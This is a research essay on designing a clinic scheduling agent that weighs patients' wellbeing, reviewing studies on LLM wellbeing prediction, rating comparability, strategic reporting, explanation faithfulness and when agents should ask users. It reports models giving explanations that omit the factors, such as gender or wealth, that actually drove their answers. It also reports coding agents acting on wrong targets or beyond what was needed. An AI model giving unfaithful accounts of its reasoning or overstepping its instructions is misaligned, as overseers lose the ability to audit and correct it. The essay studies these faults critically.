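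Pataranutaporn and colleagues blame this partly on training data that mostly describe rich countries. The models also overestimated the importance of education and underestimated the importance of feeling in control of one's life. *Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Simulating Regional Psychological Structures* (2025), a Chinese study, found similar mistakes. More extraverted people were happier in the survey data but less happy in the model's simulation.

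Extra information helped only partly. When the team told Claude 3.5 Haiku that average life satisfaction is usually lower in sub-Saharan countries, its errors there fell substantially, but its predictions also changed for Latin America, which the added sentence didn't mention.

Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, tested six newer models on 93,901 people from the same survey. All six predicted ratings that varied less than people's own. Within income groups, the standard deviation of people's own ratings was 2.17. The standard deviation of the models' predictions was between 24% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) and 60% (GPT-5.6 Luna) lower.

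Some narrowing of the spread is inevitable, even for a good predictor, and standard statistical methods narrowed it too. If two people have identical profiles but one rates life at 4 and the other at 8, the best single guess for both is 6. An agent that used this guess would underestimate how badly off the first person is and give that person too little weight.

The spread also gives a rough benchmark for the 2025 errors. If ratings within an income group followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.17, someone who always guessed the group's mean would be off by about 1.7 points on average. By that standard, dozens of facts about each person improved the older models' estimates little, if at all.

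The newer models did better on broad patterns. In the survey, life satisfaction varies more among people with low incomes than among people with high incomes, and all six models reproduced this. Powdthavee suggests that such patterns could indicate where checking with real people matters most. In a follow-up with 2,000 profiles, deleting income from the profiles hardly changed Claude Sonnet 5's pattern, presumably because facts such as education and occupation gave similar information. A clinic that removed income from its files might therefore still get estimates that reflect it.

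For the swap, the agent would have to predict a change in wellbeing, such as how nine more days of waiting would affect Ben, but these tests measure overall levels. When Powdthavee changed only the income in a profile, Claude's prediction rose by 0.15 points for each step up a ten-step income scale. Nobody's income actually changed, so the experiment can't show whether the predicted rise was right.

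### Whether one person's 3 equals another's

Suppose Ana and Ben both predict their own wellbeing perfectly. The swap would take Ana from 4 to 7 on a ten-point scale and Ben from 8 to 6. Adding the changes gives 3 − 2 = 1, so the swap appears to do more good than harm. But if one point on Ben's scale represents twice as much wellbeing as one on Ana's, his loss is worth 4 of her points and the total is −1.

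The difference doesn't show in their choices. Hendrycks and colleagues note that utilities are defined only up to a positive affine transformation, so anyone can multiply all of Ben's numbers by a positive constant, or add a constant to them, without changing which options he prefers. When the clinic looks at changes in these numbers, the added constant cancels out but the multiplier remains.

The other sources don't solve this either. A relative who rates Ben's loss uses their own idea of a 3. The care robot's formula gives −0.97 to every resident who misses a first dose of insulin, as if all were equally affected. The ETHICS task puts everyone on the scale of a typical American.

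Language and survey methods can also affect how people use a scale. *Life satisfaction in three Namibian cultures* compared English, Khoekhoe and Oshiwambo speakers. The questionnaire worked across all three groups only after the researchers dropped an idiomatically worded item. English speakers reported somewhat higher satisfaction, but this may be partly because they filled in a paper form while the others answered an interviewer.

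One remedy is to have everyone rate the same described cases. Ana and Ben might both rate a mild headache and a toothache that prevents sleep. If Ana puts them 4 points apart and Ben puts them 2 points apart, the clinic can count each of his points as two of hers. This assumes the gap between the two cases is equally large for both of them. If Ben minds toothache less than Ana does, the correction exaggerates his losses.

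The clinic could instead stretch each person's ratings so that their worst experience is 0 and their best is 10. That gives someone whose worst experience was a headache the same range as someone who has had cancer pain. Jeremy's cap on each person's rating has a similar effect.

A third approach is to ask both patients how much money they would give up to get the outcome they want. Money is a common unit, but a hundred dollars means more to Ben if he is struggling to pay rent. Each approach depends on an assumption about what is equal across people, and ratings alone can't show which assumption is right.

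### People who gain from a high rating

The people in these studies had little reason to exaggerate. Moeck and colleagues paid participants for completing surveys, regardless of how they felt, and World Values Survey respondents don't get earlier appointments by reporting that they are unhappy. At the clinic, Ana can get Ben's slot by entering a higher number. If Ben knows this, he can raise his number too, and once both enter the maximum, the ratings no longer help the clinic decide between them.

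Using another source changes who can exaggerate and how. A relative who wants the best for the patient may overstate the need. If the clinic uses a formula, Ana can report whichever symptoms raise her score, and if it uses a language model, she can write a more dramatic message. The organisation that runs the system may also prefer a particular answer. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates about algorithms that predict patients' treatment preferences. Although 21 supported the idea, one of the main concerns was that someone might use the predictions to deny patients expensive care.

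Checking evidence is the most obvious remedy, but it has limits. Ben's train ticket proves only what he paid, and a clinician's examination may not settle how much pain Ana is in. Asking for proof also disadvantages people without paperwork, such as a patient who loses a day of informal work.

Another option is to give each patient a fixed number of points to spend on requests over a year, so that exaggerating now leaves fewer points for later. This works best for people who make many similar requests. A patient who needs only one appointment can spend all their points on it, while someone with a chronic illness may run out.

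Economists have also designed payments that make honesty the best strategy. Under one such rule, anyone whose answer changes the outcome pays what the change costs the others. Suppose the swap is worth $30 to Ana and would cost Ben $40. If both are honest, Ben keeps his slot. If Ana claims the swap is worth $50, she gets the slot but pays $40 for something worth $30 to her, so lying leaves her $10 worse off. The money can't go to Ben, or he would have a reason to overstate his loss. The rule also favours patients who can afford to pay, which would make it hard to defend in a clinic.

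The clinic could also rely on ratings that patients gave before anything depended on them. Ana had no reason to inflate the pain score she gave the nurse a month ago. But her pain may have changed since then, and once patients learn that a high score can get them an earlier slot, they have a reason to inflate it at every visit.

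## What each arrangement lets people inspect

Suppose the clinic's agent turns Ana down and she complains. Whoever handles the complaint will probably ask three questions:

- Which inputs did the agent use?
- Where did each input come from?
- How did the inputs produce the verdict?

How many of these questions the clinic can answer depends on how it built the agent. The table assumes the agent keeps a complete log.

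| Arrangement | Which inputs | Where each came from | How they produced the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry form with a formula, such as Jeremy | Every value on the form | The person who typed it, but not that person's reasons | Anyone can redo the sum |
| Logical context detection, such as JUNO | Every belief that held at the time | A written rule, or an outside system such as a smoke detector | Anyone can follow the rules step by step |
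| Language-model extraction with a readable rule | Every feature and value on the list | The language model, but not why it chose the value | Anyone can reapply the rule |
| Language model alone | The text it received, but not which parts mattered | Unclear, because the text and the training both contribute | Only the model's own explanation, which may be wrong |

Even a complete log can't list an input that the agent never had, such as Ben's lost pay in the JUNO-style agent.

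### A readable rule and an unexplained value

Suppose the clinic has a language model read the files and fill in each patient's pain level. A simple rule then approves a swap only if the person asking is in severe pain and the other patient isn't. The model reads Ana's file and writes "pain: mild", so the rule rejects her request. An inspector can see the value and confirm that the refusal follows from it, but can't see why the model wrote "mild". The log would be the same whether the model relied on the score of 2 from a month ago, took her polite wording as a sign that she was coping, or associated her age with minor complaints.

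The readable rule therefore explains only the last step. That is still useful, because the inspector can compare "mild" with Ana's message, correct it and reapply the rule. The clinic could also require the language model to quote a passage supporting each value. The inspector could then check the passage, but the model might produce a value first and then pick a passage that fits it.

When people enter the values, an inspector knows who chose them but may not know why. If Ben rates the delay at −30, the log can record that the number came from him. Unless the form also asks for his reasons, nobody else can tell whether −30 reflects his lost pay, his pain or a misreading of the new date. The clinic can ask him, but if it asks a few months later, he may not remember.

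Experts can also set numbers without giving reasons for them. Hooker and Kim discuss a patient who refuses a dose that would only make them more comfortable. In their version of the scoring, notifying a doctor gets 1 for benefit and −2 for autonomy, and not notifying gets −1 and 2. Anderson and Anderson's method takes such levels from ethicists' intuitions, and Hooker and Kim object that an intuition is not an argument. An inspector could find out which ethicist set the levels, but couldn't tell from them why autonomy should range twice as widely as benefit.

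### Whether a language model's stated reasons are the real ones

When a language model gives the verdict on its own, an inspector can examine little besides the model's explanation. Few evaluations of moral reasoning check whether that explanation is faithful, meaning that the stated reasons produced the verdict. Kierans and colleagues cite a survey, *Beyond Verdicts* by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, which found that evaluations of models' justifications mostly rely on surface checks or subjective ratings, which don't test whether the reasoning supports the decision.

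Outside ethics, researchers often test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by planting a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes one version, in which researchers randomly pick an answer the model didn't give and add a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to that answer without mentioning the professor in its written reasoning, the usual test counts the reasoning as unfaithful. But the paper argues that a model can mention a hint without relying on it, and that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning one. Newer models also follow hints less often, so these tests reveal less about them.

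In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) changed ordinary facts in a question and compared each fact's effect on the model's answer with how often the model's explanations mentioned it. In one example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job, and it chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations mentioned age and personal qualities but never gender.

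For their main tests, they used 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. They asked each version of a question 50 times. To measure a fact's effect, they calculated how far the distribution of answers shifted when they changed or removed it, using the same divergence as COMETH. One medical question describes a 19-year-old who collapsed at cheerleading practice and asks how to manage her condition in the long term. These are some of the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

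| Fact about the patient | Effect on the answer | Share of explanations that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental state on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |

The fact with the largest effect never appeared in the explanations. Matton and colleagues summarised faithfulness as a correlation, where 1 means that facts appear in explanations in proportion to their effects. On the medical questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. Scores on the social bias questions were higher, from 0.56 to 0.75. With only 30 questions per set, the margins of error are wide (0.05 to 0.65 for GPT-4o on the medical set), so the ranking of the models is uncertain.

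A model can give a reasonable answer but explain it unfaithfully. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asks which is generally incompetent. All three models nearly always answered that this was undetermined, and the two GPT models explained that the question was ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the references to wealth, leaving the question just as ambiguous, both GPT models often picked one of the men. The mention of wealth had apparently triggered caution from their safety training, and their explanations left out this influence.

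Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 newer models and reached a more favourable conclusion. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They collected 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets, on topics including heart disease, income and driverless-car dilemmas. Five other language models saw a model's answer to the first case and predicted its answer to the second, once without its explanation and once with it. The score is the share of prediction errors that the explanation removed:

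gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observers are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the explanation has removed a third of their errors. Explanations from all 18 models helped, with gains ranging from 11% to 36.5%. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations also helped human participants, though the benefit depended on how the researchers changed the questions.

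The average gain was highest on diabetes cases, at 42.8%, and lowest on moral dilemmas, at 6.0%. With a 6.0% gain, observers who made 30 mistakes without the explanation would still make about 28 with it. In one dilemma, a car kills four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 continued straight, and its explanation was that the numbers were equal, so it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men. An inspector who read only the first explanation would probably have approved of the principle and missed the role of gender. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

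Each model answered each case only once, so some reversals are random. The team estimates that this randomness explains about a third of the gap between the actual gain and a perfect one for Qwen3-32B, and about a seventh for Gemma 3 27B. A low gain on moral dilemmas could also mean that the explanations are incomplete rather than false. For instance, they may give the deciding factor in one case but not how the model would rank it against other factors.

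When Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, between 88% and 95% of the gain in prediction remained. The small loss suggests that models have some knowledge of their own reasoning. But an outsider could supply most of the benefit by thinking about why anyone would give that answer, so an explanation can help with prediction without describing what happened inside the model.

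Two other studies from 2026 compared models' stated moral reasons with their own choices and with people's reasons. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600 answers from 13 models to six classic dilemmas. Other language models graded the answers using psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development and placed 86% in the top two stages, compared with about 20% for human adults. Some models gave high-stage arguments for choices that the researchers associated with lower stages, which the researchers call logical incoherence. That term is probably too strong, because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and people can defend the same choice with reasons from different stages.

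In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had people and seven models judge 500 short cases and, for many of their judgements, select the principles behind them from a list. The three strongest models matched the majority human verdict 88% to 89% of the time. To compare two judges' reasons, the team divided the number of principles both had selected by the number at least one had selected. If a person chose harm and promise-keeping and a model chose harm and respect, the overlap would be 1/3.

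On everyday moral questions, the average overlap between a person and a model was 0.35, compared with 0.42 between two people. The team concludes that agreement on verdicts hides systematic differences in reasons. Its data support this, but people also differed from one another nearly as much as they differed from the models. The study doesn't test whether a model's stated reasons are what caused its answer, and Machidon and colleagues caution against treating them as evidence of the cause.

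### Changing one feature at a time

A clinic can run a small version of Matton and colleagues' test on its own agent. Suppose a language model working alone refuses the swap and explains that Ben's slot is confirmed and Ana's pain is mild. The clinic could then:

1. Run the original case several times to see how much the verdict varies by chance.
2. Pick a feature to change and write down what the explanation implies will happen.
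3. Change only that feature and run the case the same number of times.
4. Repeat this with a feature that the explanation doesn't mention.

With invented results, the outcome might look like this:

| Change to the case | What the explanation implies | Approvals in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 3 |
| Ana describes her pain as severe | More approvals | 4 |
| Ana doesn't complain about the parking | No difference | 15 |

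The difference between 3 and 4 approvals could easily be chance, but the difference between 3 and 15 almost certainly isn't. Ana's pain had little or no effect in this test, while a complaint that the explanation never mentioned had a large effect. Without looking inside the model, the clinic found a specific fault to fix.

The explanation may still be true if the verdict doesn't change. Suppose the model would refuse a swap if the other slot is confirmed, and would also refuse if the pain is mild. If the clinic changes Ana's pain to severe, the model still refuses because the other slot is still confirmed, even though both stated reasons are genuine. The clinic would have to change both features together to find this out. Mayne and colleagues allowed their pairs of cases to differ in up to two features, partly because features can interact.

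Related facts can also hide a fact's effect. If the clinic deletes Ana's pain score but leaves a prescription for strong painkillers, the model can infer the pain from the prescription, and the score will seem not to matter. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes fails this way. They also used GPT-4o to write the changed questions, and it sometimes made mistakes. A clinic that edits a few cases by hand can avoid most of these mistakes.

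The check can be stricter if the explanation ranks its reasons. *LIBERTy* (2026) proposes that an explanation should rank one feature above another only if the first has a larger effect. An explanation that calls the confirmation the main reason would then fail if changing the pain affected the verdict more than changing the confirmation did. Alternatively, the clinic could ask the model for the smallest edit to the case that would reverse its verdict, then submit the edited case to see whether the verdict reverses. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examines explanations of this kind.

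When a readable rule gives the verdict, the inspector can change either the list of values or the file the language model read. Replacing "pain: mild" with "pain: severe" on the list and reapplying the rule shows whether that value decided the verdict. To find out why the model wrote "mild", the inspector has to edit the file, perhaps by deleting the month-old score, and see whether the model writes something else.

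The same check works on people's reasons. Hooker and Kim describe an ambulance driver who turns on the siren because heavy traffic will make him late for a meeting with his boss. If he would also use it when he was late to collect his children, his real reason was that he needed to be on time and could get away with it, not that he had a meeting. If a manager rates Ana's request as a low priority because of the short notice, the clinic could ask how the manager would have rated it with a week's notice.

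### Judging an agent by what it does

*Black Box Deployed* (Brophy, 2025) argues that inspectors should check whether a language model reliably behaves as a good human agent would, and whether people can correct it when it doesn't, rather than expect to read its reasons. Older standards for artificial moral agents, such as full transparency, assumed programs with explicit rules. A language model's decision depends on billions of numbers, and Brophy thinks it is a category error to look among them for reasons like a person's.

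Brophy proposes ten criteria that mostly concern behaviour. They include how well the system's actions fit widely accepted moral principles, how it responds to context, how well it resists manipulation and how readily people can correct it. One criterion, partial transparency, calls for explanations, but Brophy accepts what he calls "sound confabulation", a well-reasoned justification that the system produces after a decision and that may not describe what caused it.

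One of Brophy's examples is an imaginary driverless bus whose brakes fail. It can swerve left into five students or right into a woman with a baby. Afterwards, it could report that it had identified five people on the left and two on the right, and that its priority was to minimise casualties. Brophy considers this explanation legitimate even if the numbers didn't cause the choice. He points to research suggesting that people, too, often decide by intuition and find their reasons later.

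Brophy answers the possible objection that this is moral fakery by saying he would accept an actor who only plays a virtuous person, provided the actor reliably does what a virtuous person would do. He adds that requiring genuine understanding would rule out most advanced systems, which companies are already deploying. His evidence is limited because he put the bus scenarios to ChatGPT-4o and assessed its written answers, which don't show how a bus would behave.

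The case against Brophy's view starts from the fact that nobody can test every situation. UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, describes a *Nature* paper by the philosopher Joshua May and others, including researchers at Google DeepMind. They distinguish moral performance (producing appropriate answers) from moral competence (producing them because of morally relevant considerations). They argue that competence is probably the best evidence that a model will keep performing well at scale.

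Good performance on well-known dilemmas is weak evidence of competence, since a model may have read the dilemmas and the commentary on them. Some models have also given opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and open-ended formats. May and his co-authors propose new questions that vary relevant and irrelevant details. In their example, lying to a spouse may be acceptable to protect a surprise party, but not because it is Monday.

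These tests also judge a system from the outside, and Brophy too wants a system to respond to morally relevant features. The two sides therefore differ mainly over whether a good explanation has to be the true one.

Brophy says that partial transparency lets developers find "moral bugs" and audit the system, but he also says that the explanations may not reveal causes, which makes them unreliable for this purpose. Suppose the bus reported that it turned right because of the number of people involved, when the cause was that the jaywalking students were less visible than the standing woman. Developers who read the report would examine how the bus counts people and miss the real fault.

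Faithfulness also matters to the people a decision affects. If the clinic tells Ben that he lost his slot because he wasn't in pain, he may provide evidence that he is. If the real cause was Ana's more vivid message, his evidence won't help. We shouldn't accept a false reason from software just because a human receptionist might also have given him one. Brophy's behavioural criteria are still useful for the parts of a system that nobody can read, such as the step that turned Ana's file into "pain: mild". But an explanation should count as evidence of the cause only after it has passed a check like the one above.

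### What entering the values costs people

When people enter the values themselves, it's clear where the values came from, but people may have to reveal private facts. If Ben explains his rating of −30, an inspector can check it against his payslip or notice that he misread the new date. The clinic's records will then also show that his employer doesn't pay him for medical appointments. If he enters only the number, he keeps this private, but nobody can check the rating.

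Explaining the verdict can also reveal facts to the other patient. Ana is entitled to ask why the clinic refused, and the most informative answer might be that Ben would lose a day's pay. Even a refusal without an explanation can reveal something about Ben. In the earlier calculation with Ana's pain at 3, the swap did more good than harm only if Ben's pain was below 3. If Ana knows the rule and whose slot she asked for, she can infer from a refusal that his pain is at least 3. The clinic could show each patient only their own inputs and let an independent reviewer see all of them, though Ana would then have to trust the reviewer.

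Automatic inference also raises a privacy problem, since the software may read Ben's emails and prescriptions without his knowledge. A form at least lets him decide what to disclose. But if the agent treats an empty field as zero, he is under some pressure to answer, because he could lose his slot by keeping his finances to himself. A form could reduce that pressure by asking for less detail, such as whether the change would cost him money, but not how much or why.

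The other drawback is that blame tends to fall on whoever typed the number. Brophy sets aside the question of who is culpable but suggests that developers, trainers, regulators and users would have to share responsibility for a language model's actions. An entry form can make the user alone seem responsible, even when the designer's choices decided the outcome.

Suppose a receptionist using the formula with duration thinks Ana's relief deserves an intensity of 1.5. That would give the swap a total of +0.6, but the scale has only whole numbers. The receptionist enters 1, the total becomes −0.6 and Ana stays in pain. In the log, the receptionist appears to have underrated Ana's relief, although the designer left 1.5 off the scale. The nurse who wrote down a pain score of 2 a month ago is in a similar position, because she didn't know that an agent would later use the score to decide who got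 an appointment.

To assign responsibility fairly, an inspector needs a log that records who entered the value, the question and scale that person saw, the date, whether the value was a default, and what the person knew about its purpose. The clinic could also show users the verdict before it takes effect, so that the receptionist would notice the refusal and could object. But a user who can see the verdict and change the value can also keep adjusting it until the agent gives the answer they want. An inspector could catch this only if the log kept every entry.

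## When an agent should ask the user

Ana knows how bad her pain is today, but she gains if she overstates it. The agent could estimate her pain from her file instead, though the last score there is a month old. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, offers a rule for such cases: ask if the expected improvement in the decision is greater than the cost of asking. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, trace the idea to a 1961 book by Raiffa and Schlaifer and apply it to AI agents:

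net value of a question = expected score after the answer − expected score without asking − cost of asking

The cost includes the person's time and effort, any delay, and whatever private facts the person has to reveal.

### What Ana's answer is worth

In the earlier calculation with duration, the swap scored +1.8 if Ana's pain was severe (a relief intensity of 2) and −0.6 if it was mild (a relief intensity of 1). Leaving the bookings alone scores 0. Suppose her file suggests a 60% chance that her pain is severe.

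If the agent doesn't ask, it should swap, because the expected score of swapping is 0.6 × 1.8 + 0.4 × (−0.6) = 0.84. If it asks and the answer is perfectly reliable, it swaps only when the pain is severe, and the expected score rises to 0.6 × 1.8 = 1.08. The answer is therefore worth 0.24, because it gives the agent a 40% chance of avoiding a loss of 0.6.

Real answers are less reliable. Suppose Ana's answer is right 90% of the time, whether her pain is severe or mild:

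| Ana's pain | Her answer | Probability | Score if the agent swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | "Severe" | 0.54 | +1.8 |
| Severe | "Mild" | 0.06 | +1.8 |
| Mild | "Severe" | 0.04 | −0.6 |
| Mild | "Mild" | 0.36 | −0.6 |

Swapping after "severe" adds 0.54 × 1.8 − 0.04 × 0.6 = 0.948 to the expected score. Swapping after "mild" would add 0.06 × 1.8 − 0.36 × 0.6 = −0.108, so the agent leaves the bookings unchanged in that case. Swapping whatever the answer would add 0.948 − 0.108 = 0.84, so knowing the answer raises the expected score by 0.948 − 0.84, or about 0.11.

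If Ana is right only 75% of the time, swapping after she answers "mild" would add 0.15 × 1.8 − 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.09. The agent should then swap whatever she says, so asking her doesn't improve the decision. Asking helps only if she is right more than about 82% of the time. This threshold is high because wrongly refusing a patient in severe pain loses 1.8, while wrongly approving a patient in mild pain loses only 0.6.

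An answer is also most valuable when the agent is close to changing its decision, which isn't always when it is most uncertain. With perfect answers, the value is 0.30 if the chance of severe pain is 50%, but 0.45 if the chance is 25%, where swapping and not swapping have the same expected score. At 95% it is only 0.03. An agent that is wrongly confident can therefore skip the question that would have corrected it. If it believes the chance is 95% when similar files suggest 60%, and asking lowers the score by 0.05, it won't ask and will miss an expected net gain of 0.19.

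The most useful person to ask may be someone other than the user. Ben's loss from the delay is 3 in the scores above. Suppose that is an average, with a 75% chance that he loses 1 and a 25% chance that he loses 9 because he forfeits a day's pay. Ana's expected gain is 3.84, so if he would lose 9, the swap does a net harm of 5.16. A reliable answer from Ben would prevent that harm, so it is worth 0.25 × 5.16 = 1.29, more than five times as much as an answer from Ana.

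### Choosing the question

An agent also has to find a question worth asking. Delphi, the program that judges short descriptions, never asks for missing context, so Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues built a companion program that does (*ClarifyDelphi*, 2022). Few studies test whether models recognise that they need more information, and *Discerning What Matters* lists *ClarifyDelphi* as a notable exception.

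ClarifyDelphi learns from simulated conversations:

1. A language model reads a situation, such as offering someone a cup of coffee, and writes a question about it.
2. Another model imagines two answers, one that strengthens the usual verdict and one that weakens it.
3. The program merges each answer into the description, and Delphi gives the probabilities that the action is bad, OK or good.
4. The question earns a higher reward the further apart the two sets of probabilities are.

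Reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, then makes high-reward questions more likely. To measure the distance, the program uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It averages the two sets of probabilities, calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence of each set from that average (the measure COMETH uses), and takes the mean of the two results. With natural logarithms, the divergence runs from 0 to about 0.69. The probabilities here are invented:

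| Question | Imagined answer | Bad | OK | Good | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who did you offer it to? | A colleague | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| | A toddler | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | |
| When did you offer it? | In the morning | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.002 |
| | In the afternoon | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.65 | |

In the main evaluation, online workers read questions about 500 situations. They first judged each situation and then said whether they could think of an answer that would support their judgement and one that would reverse it. ClarifyDelphi's questions scored 0.44 out of 1 for allowing both kinds of answer. Questions that began with "why" scored 0.37, and a version without reinforcement learning scored 0.34. Reinforcement learning improved the score, but many of the questions still couldn't have changed the workers' minds.

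Pyatkin and colleagues also tried a simpler method that writes questions with 14 different openings and keeps the one with the largest divergence. Its simulated answers reversed Delphi's verdict 33% of the time, compared with 25% for ClarifyDelphi, but its questions scored only 0.35 with people. So the questions that most affect Delphi's verdicts are not always the ones that matter most to people. Newer models may have the same problem. Sauter and Schirmer found that models and people respond most strongly to different kinds of context, so a program that follows a model's verdicts might miss questions that people consider important.

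ClarifyDelphi's reward also leaves out how likely each answer is, how much is at stake and how much it burdens the user to answer. Suppose one question has a 1% chance of revealing a loss of 5, and another has a 40% chance of revealing a loss of 0.6. The expected loss is 0.05 for the first question and 0.24 for the second, but the reward could still favour the first if its possible answers lead to verdicts that differ more.

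### Weighing a question against its cost

Newer systems try to calculate the net value of asking a question. In Dong and colleagues' method, a language model estimates the probability of each thing the user might want, simulates the answers to several multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, and works out how each answer would change the best action. The agent asks the question with the highest net value, or acts without asking if no question has a net value above zero.

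One of their tests mixes two guessing games. Identifying the right animal from 100 earns 1 point, and identifying the right disease from 15 earns 10. The researchers compared the method with simpler rules, such as asking a fixed number of questions or asking until the model feels confident enough. These are the scores with Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Cost per question | Value-of-information method | Best simpler rule |
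|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

Dong and colleagues' method loses at the two highest costs, although they say that it matches or exceeds the strongest alternatives across these costs. In the last row, it scored below the 0 that an agent could have scored by asking nothing, so it presumably overestimated how much its questions would help. However, the comparison puts the method at a disadvantage, because the researchers tuned the simpler rules separately for each cost.

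People can also correct an agent after it has acted. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a system that compares the value of asking first with the value of acting now and perhaps receiving a correction. When users could correct its answers to ambiguous questions, REVOIR asked less, and it needed fewer questions and corrections in total than the other methods in the comparison.

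In a separate test without corrections, REVOIR planned cooking tasks for users with unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. When given examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56% to 59% of each new user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask, and it needed roughly a fifth as many questions. It also scored about 6 percentage points higher than an agent that always asked, so collecting more answers doesn't guarantee a better result. Language models played the users in these tests, and they may be more tolerant and consistent than patients at a clinic.

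For the swap, acting first could be better than asking Ben. Suppose a question and a correction each carry a penalty of 0.05. Asking him every time incurs the full 0.05. Moving him and letting him object incurs it only in the 25% of cases where he loses pay, so the average penalty is about 0.01. But this works only if Ben reads the message in time and the clinic can fully undo the change. His objection comes too late if he has already cancelled his leave or someone has treated Ana in his slot.

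A search may also make the question unnecessary. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model agents that can look for a missing fact in existing records, ask a person, or get on with other work. If the records contain the fact with probability p, and each search finds it with probability α when it is there, then after k failed searches:

chance that the next search succeeds = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k)

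With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the chance is 30% for the first search, 21% for the second and 14% for the third. An agent with nothing else to do should often search a few times before asking, but one with other work should often ask sooner, because the person can reply while it works. At the clinic, the agent could message Ben and then look for a cancellation. If it finds a free slot for Ana before he replies, it can withdraw the question.

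Wang and colleagues also show that when several agents share one person, which question that person should answer first depends on everything else in the queue. A receptionist might leave an urgent question for a moment because the agent will probably find the answer itself, and first deal with one that no record can answer. In simulations, a policy that estimates how pairs of tasks delay each other reduced losses by 18% to 31% compared with three common rules. But Wang and colleagues assume that every answer is correct, so in their model a reply from Ana would settle the matter even if she were right only 75% of the time.

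### How often agents ask in practice

An agent with no such calculation built in has to judge for itself when to ask. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on scenarios in which they could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. The models chose to ask for permission fairly often when they only had to judge a proposed action, but all ten asked the user less when they had to carry out 48 of the same tasks with software tools. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate of asking fell from 47.5% to 4.2%.

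The tasks also did not show the proposed action or mention permission, so the cause of the drop is unclear. But if a clinic tests its agent by asking "Should you check with Ben first?", the answer could be much more cautious than the agent's later behaviour. More reasoning may not fix this, since Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when its reasoning effort was above low.

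Agents can also guess which object an instruction refers to. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode) 2,208 instructions for managing software systems, most of them deliberately vague. Depending on the agent and model, 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which the agent acted affected the wrong object or went further than necessary. Agents acted on the wrong object mainly because the target was ambiguous. At the clinic, this would be like an agent being asked to move "Ben's appointment" when two Bens have bookings, and picking one.

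Signs that a mistake would be serious barely reduced how often the coding agents acted, but Pochampally found that raising the stakes cut the rate of acting by 0 to 65 percentage points, depending on the model. Making an action irreversible cut it by 17 to 63 points. Some of these comparisons changed more than one thing at a time, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain.

*AgentAbstain* (2026), another benchmark, fails an agent that silently guesses between two meanings, even if the guess is reasonable. It also includes instructions with requirements that can't all be met, such as "give Ana tomorrow's nine o'clock slot, but don't move anyone" when Ben already has that slot. An agent can pass some high-stakes cases by doing the safe part of the task and asking before it does the rest. For example, it could check the appointment book for free slots before asking whether to move Ben.

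Explicit rules help a lot. When a written policy determined the right choice, the three models Pochampally tested made that choice at least 97% of the time. The clinic should therefore write "get Ben's agreement before moving a confirmed slot" rather than "ask when appropriate". Those tests used simple cases, so it would be safer still to have ordinary software block the swap until Ben's agreement is on file.

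### When to ask and when to infer

The calculation explains why certain conditions favour asking and others favour inference, and also where each one fails:

| Condition | Favours | Reason | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fact is private | Asking | Records leave it uncertain | No answer could change the verdict |
| People disagree about the values involved | Asking | The agent has no agreed weights to infer | The user has no authority to settle the matter |
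| The stakes are high | Asking | A mistake costs more | The person gains more by lying |
| There is time to answer | Asking | Waiting costs little | Nobody replies |
| The case is urgent | Inference | Waiting can cost more than a mistake | A phone call would settle it |
| There are many small decisions | Inference | Each answer is worth less than the interruption | One answer covers many cases |
| The user has an interest in the outcome | Inference | The answer is less reliable | Someone can check it, or a lie wouldn't help |
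| An affected party is out of reach | Inference | Nobody can give the answer | The agent can leave things as they are |

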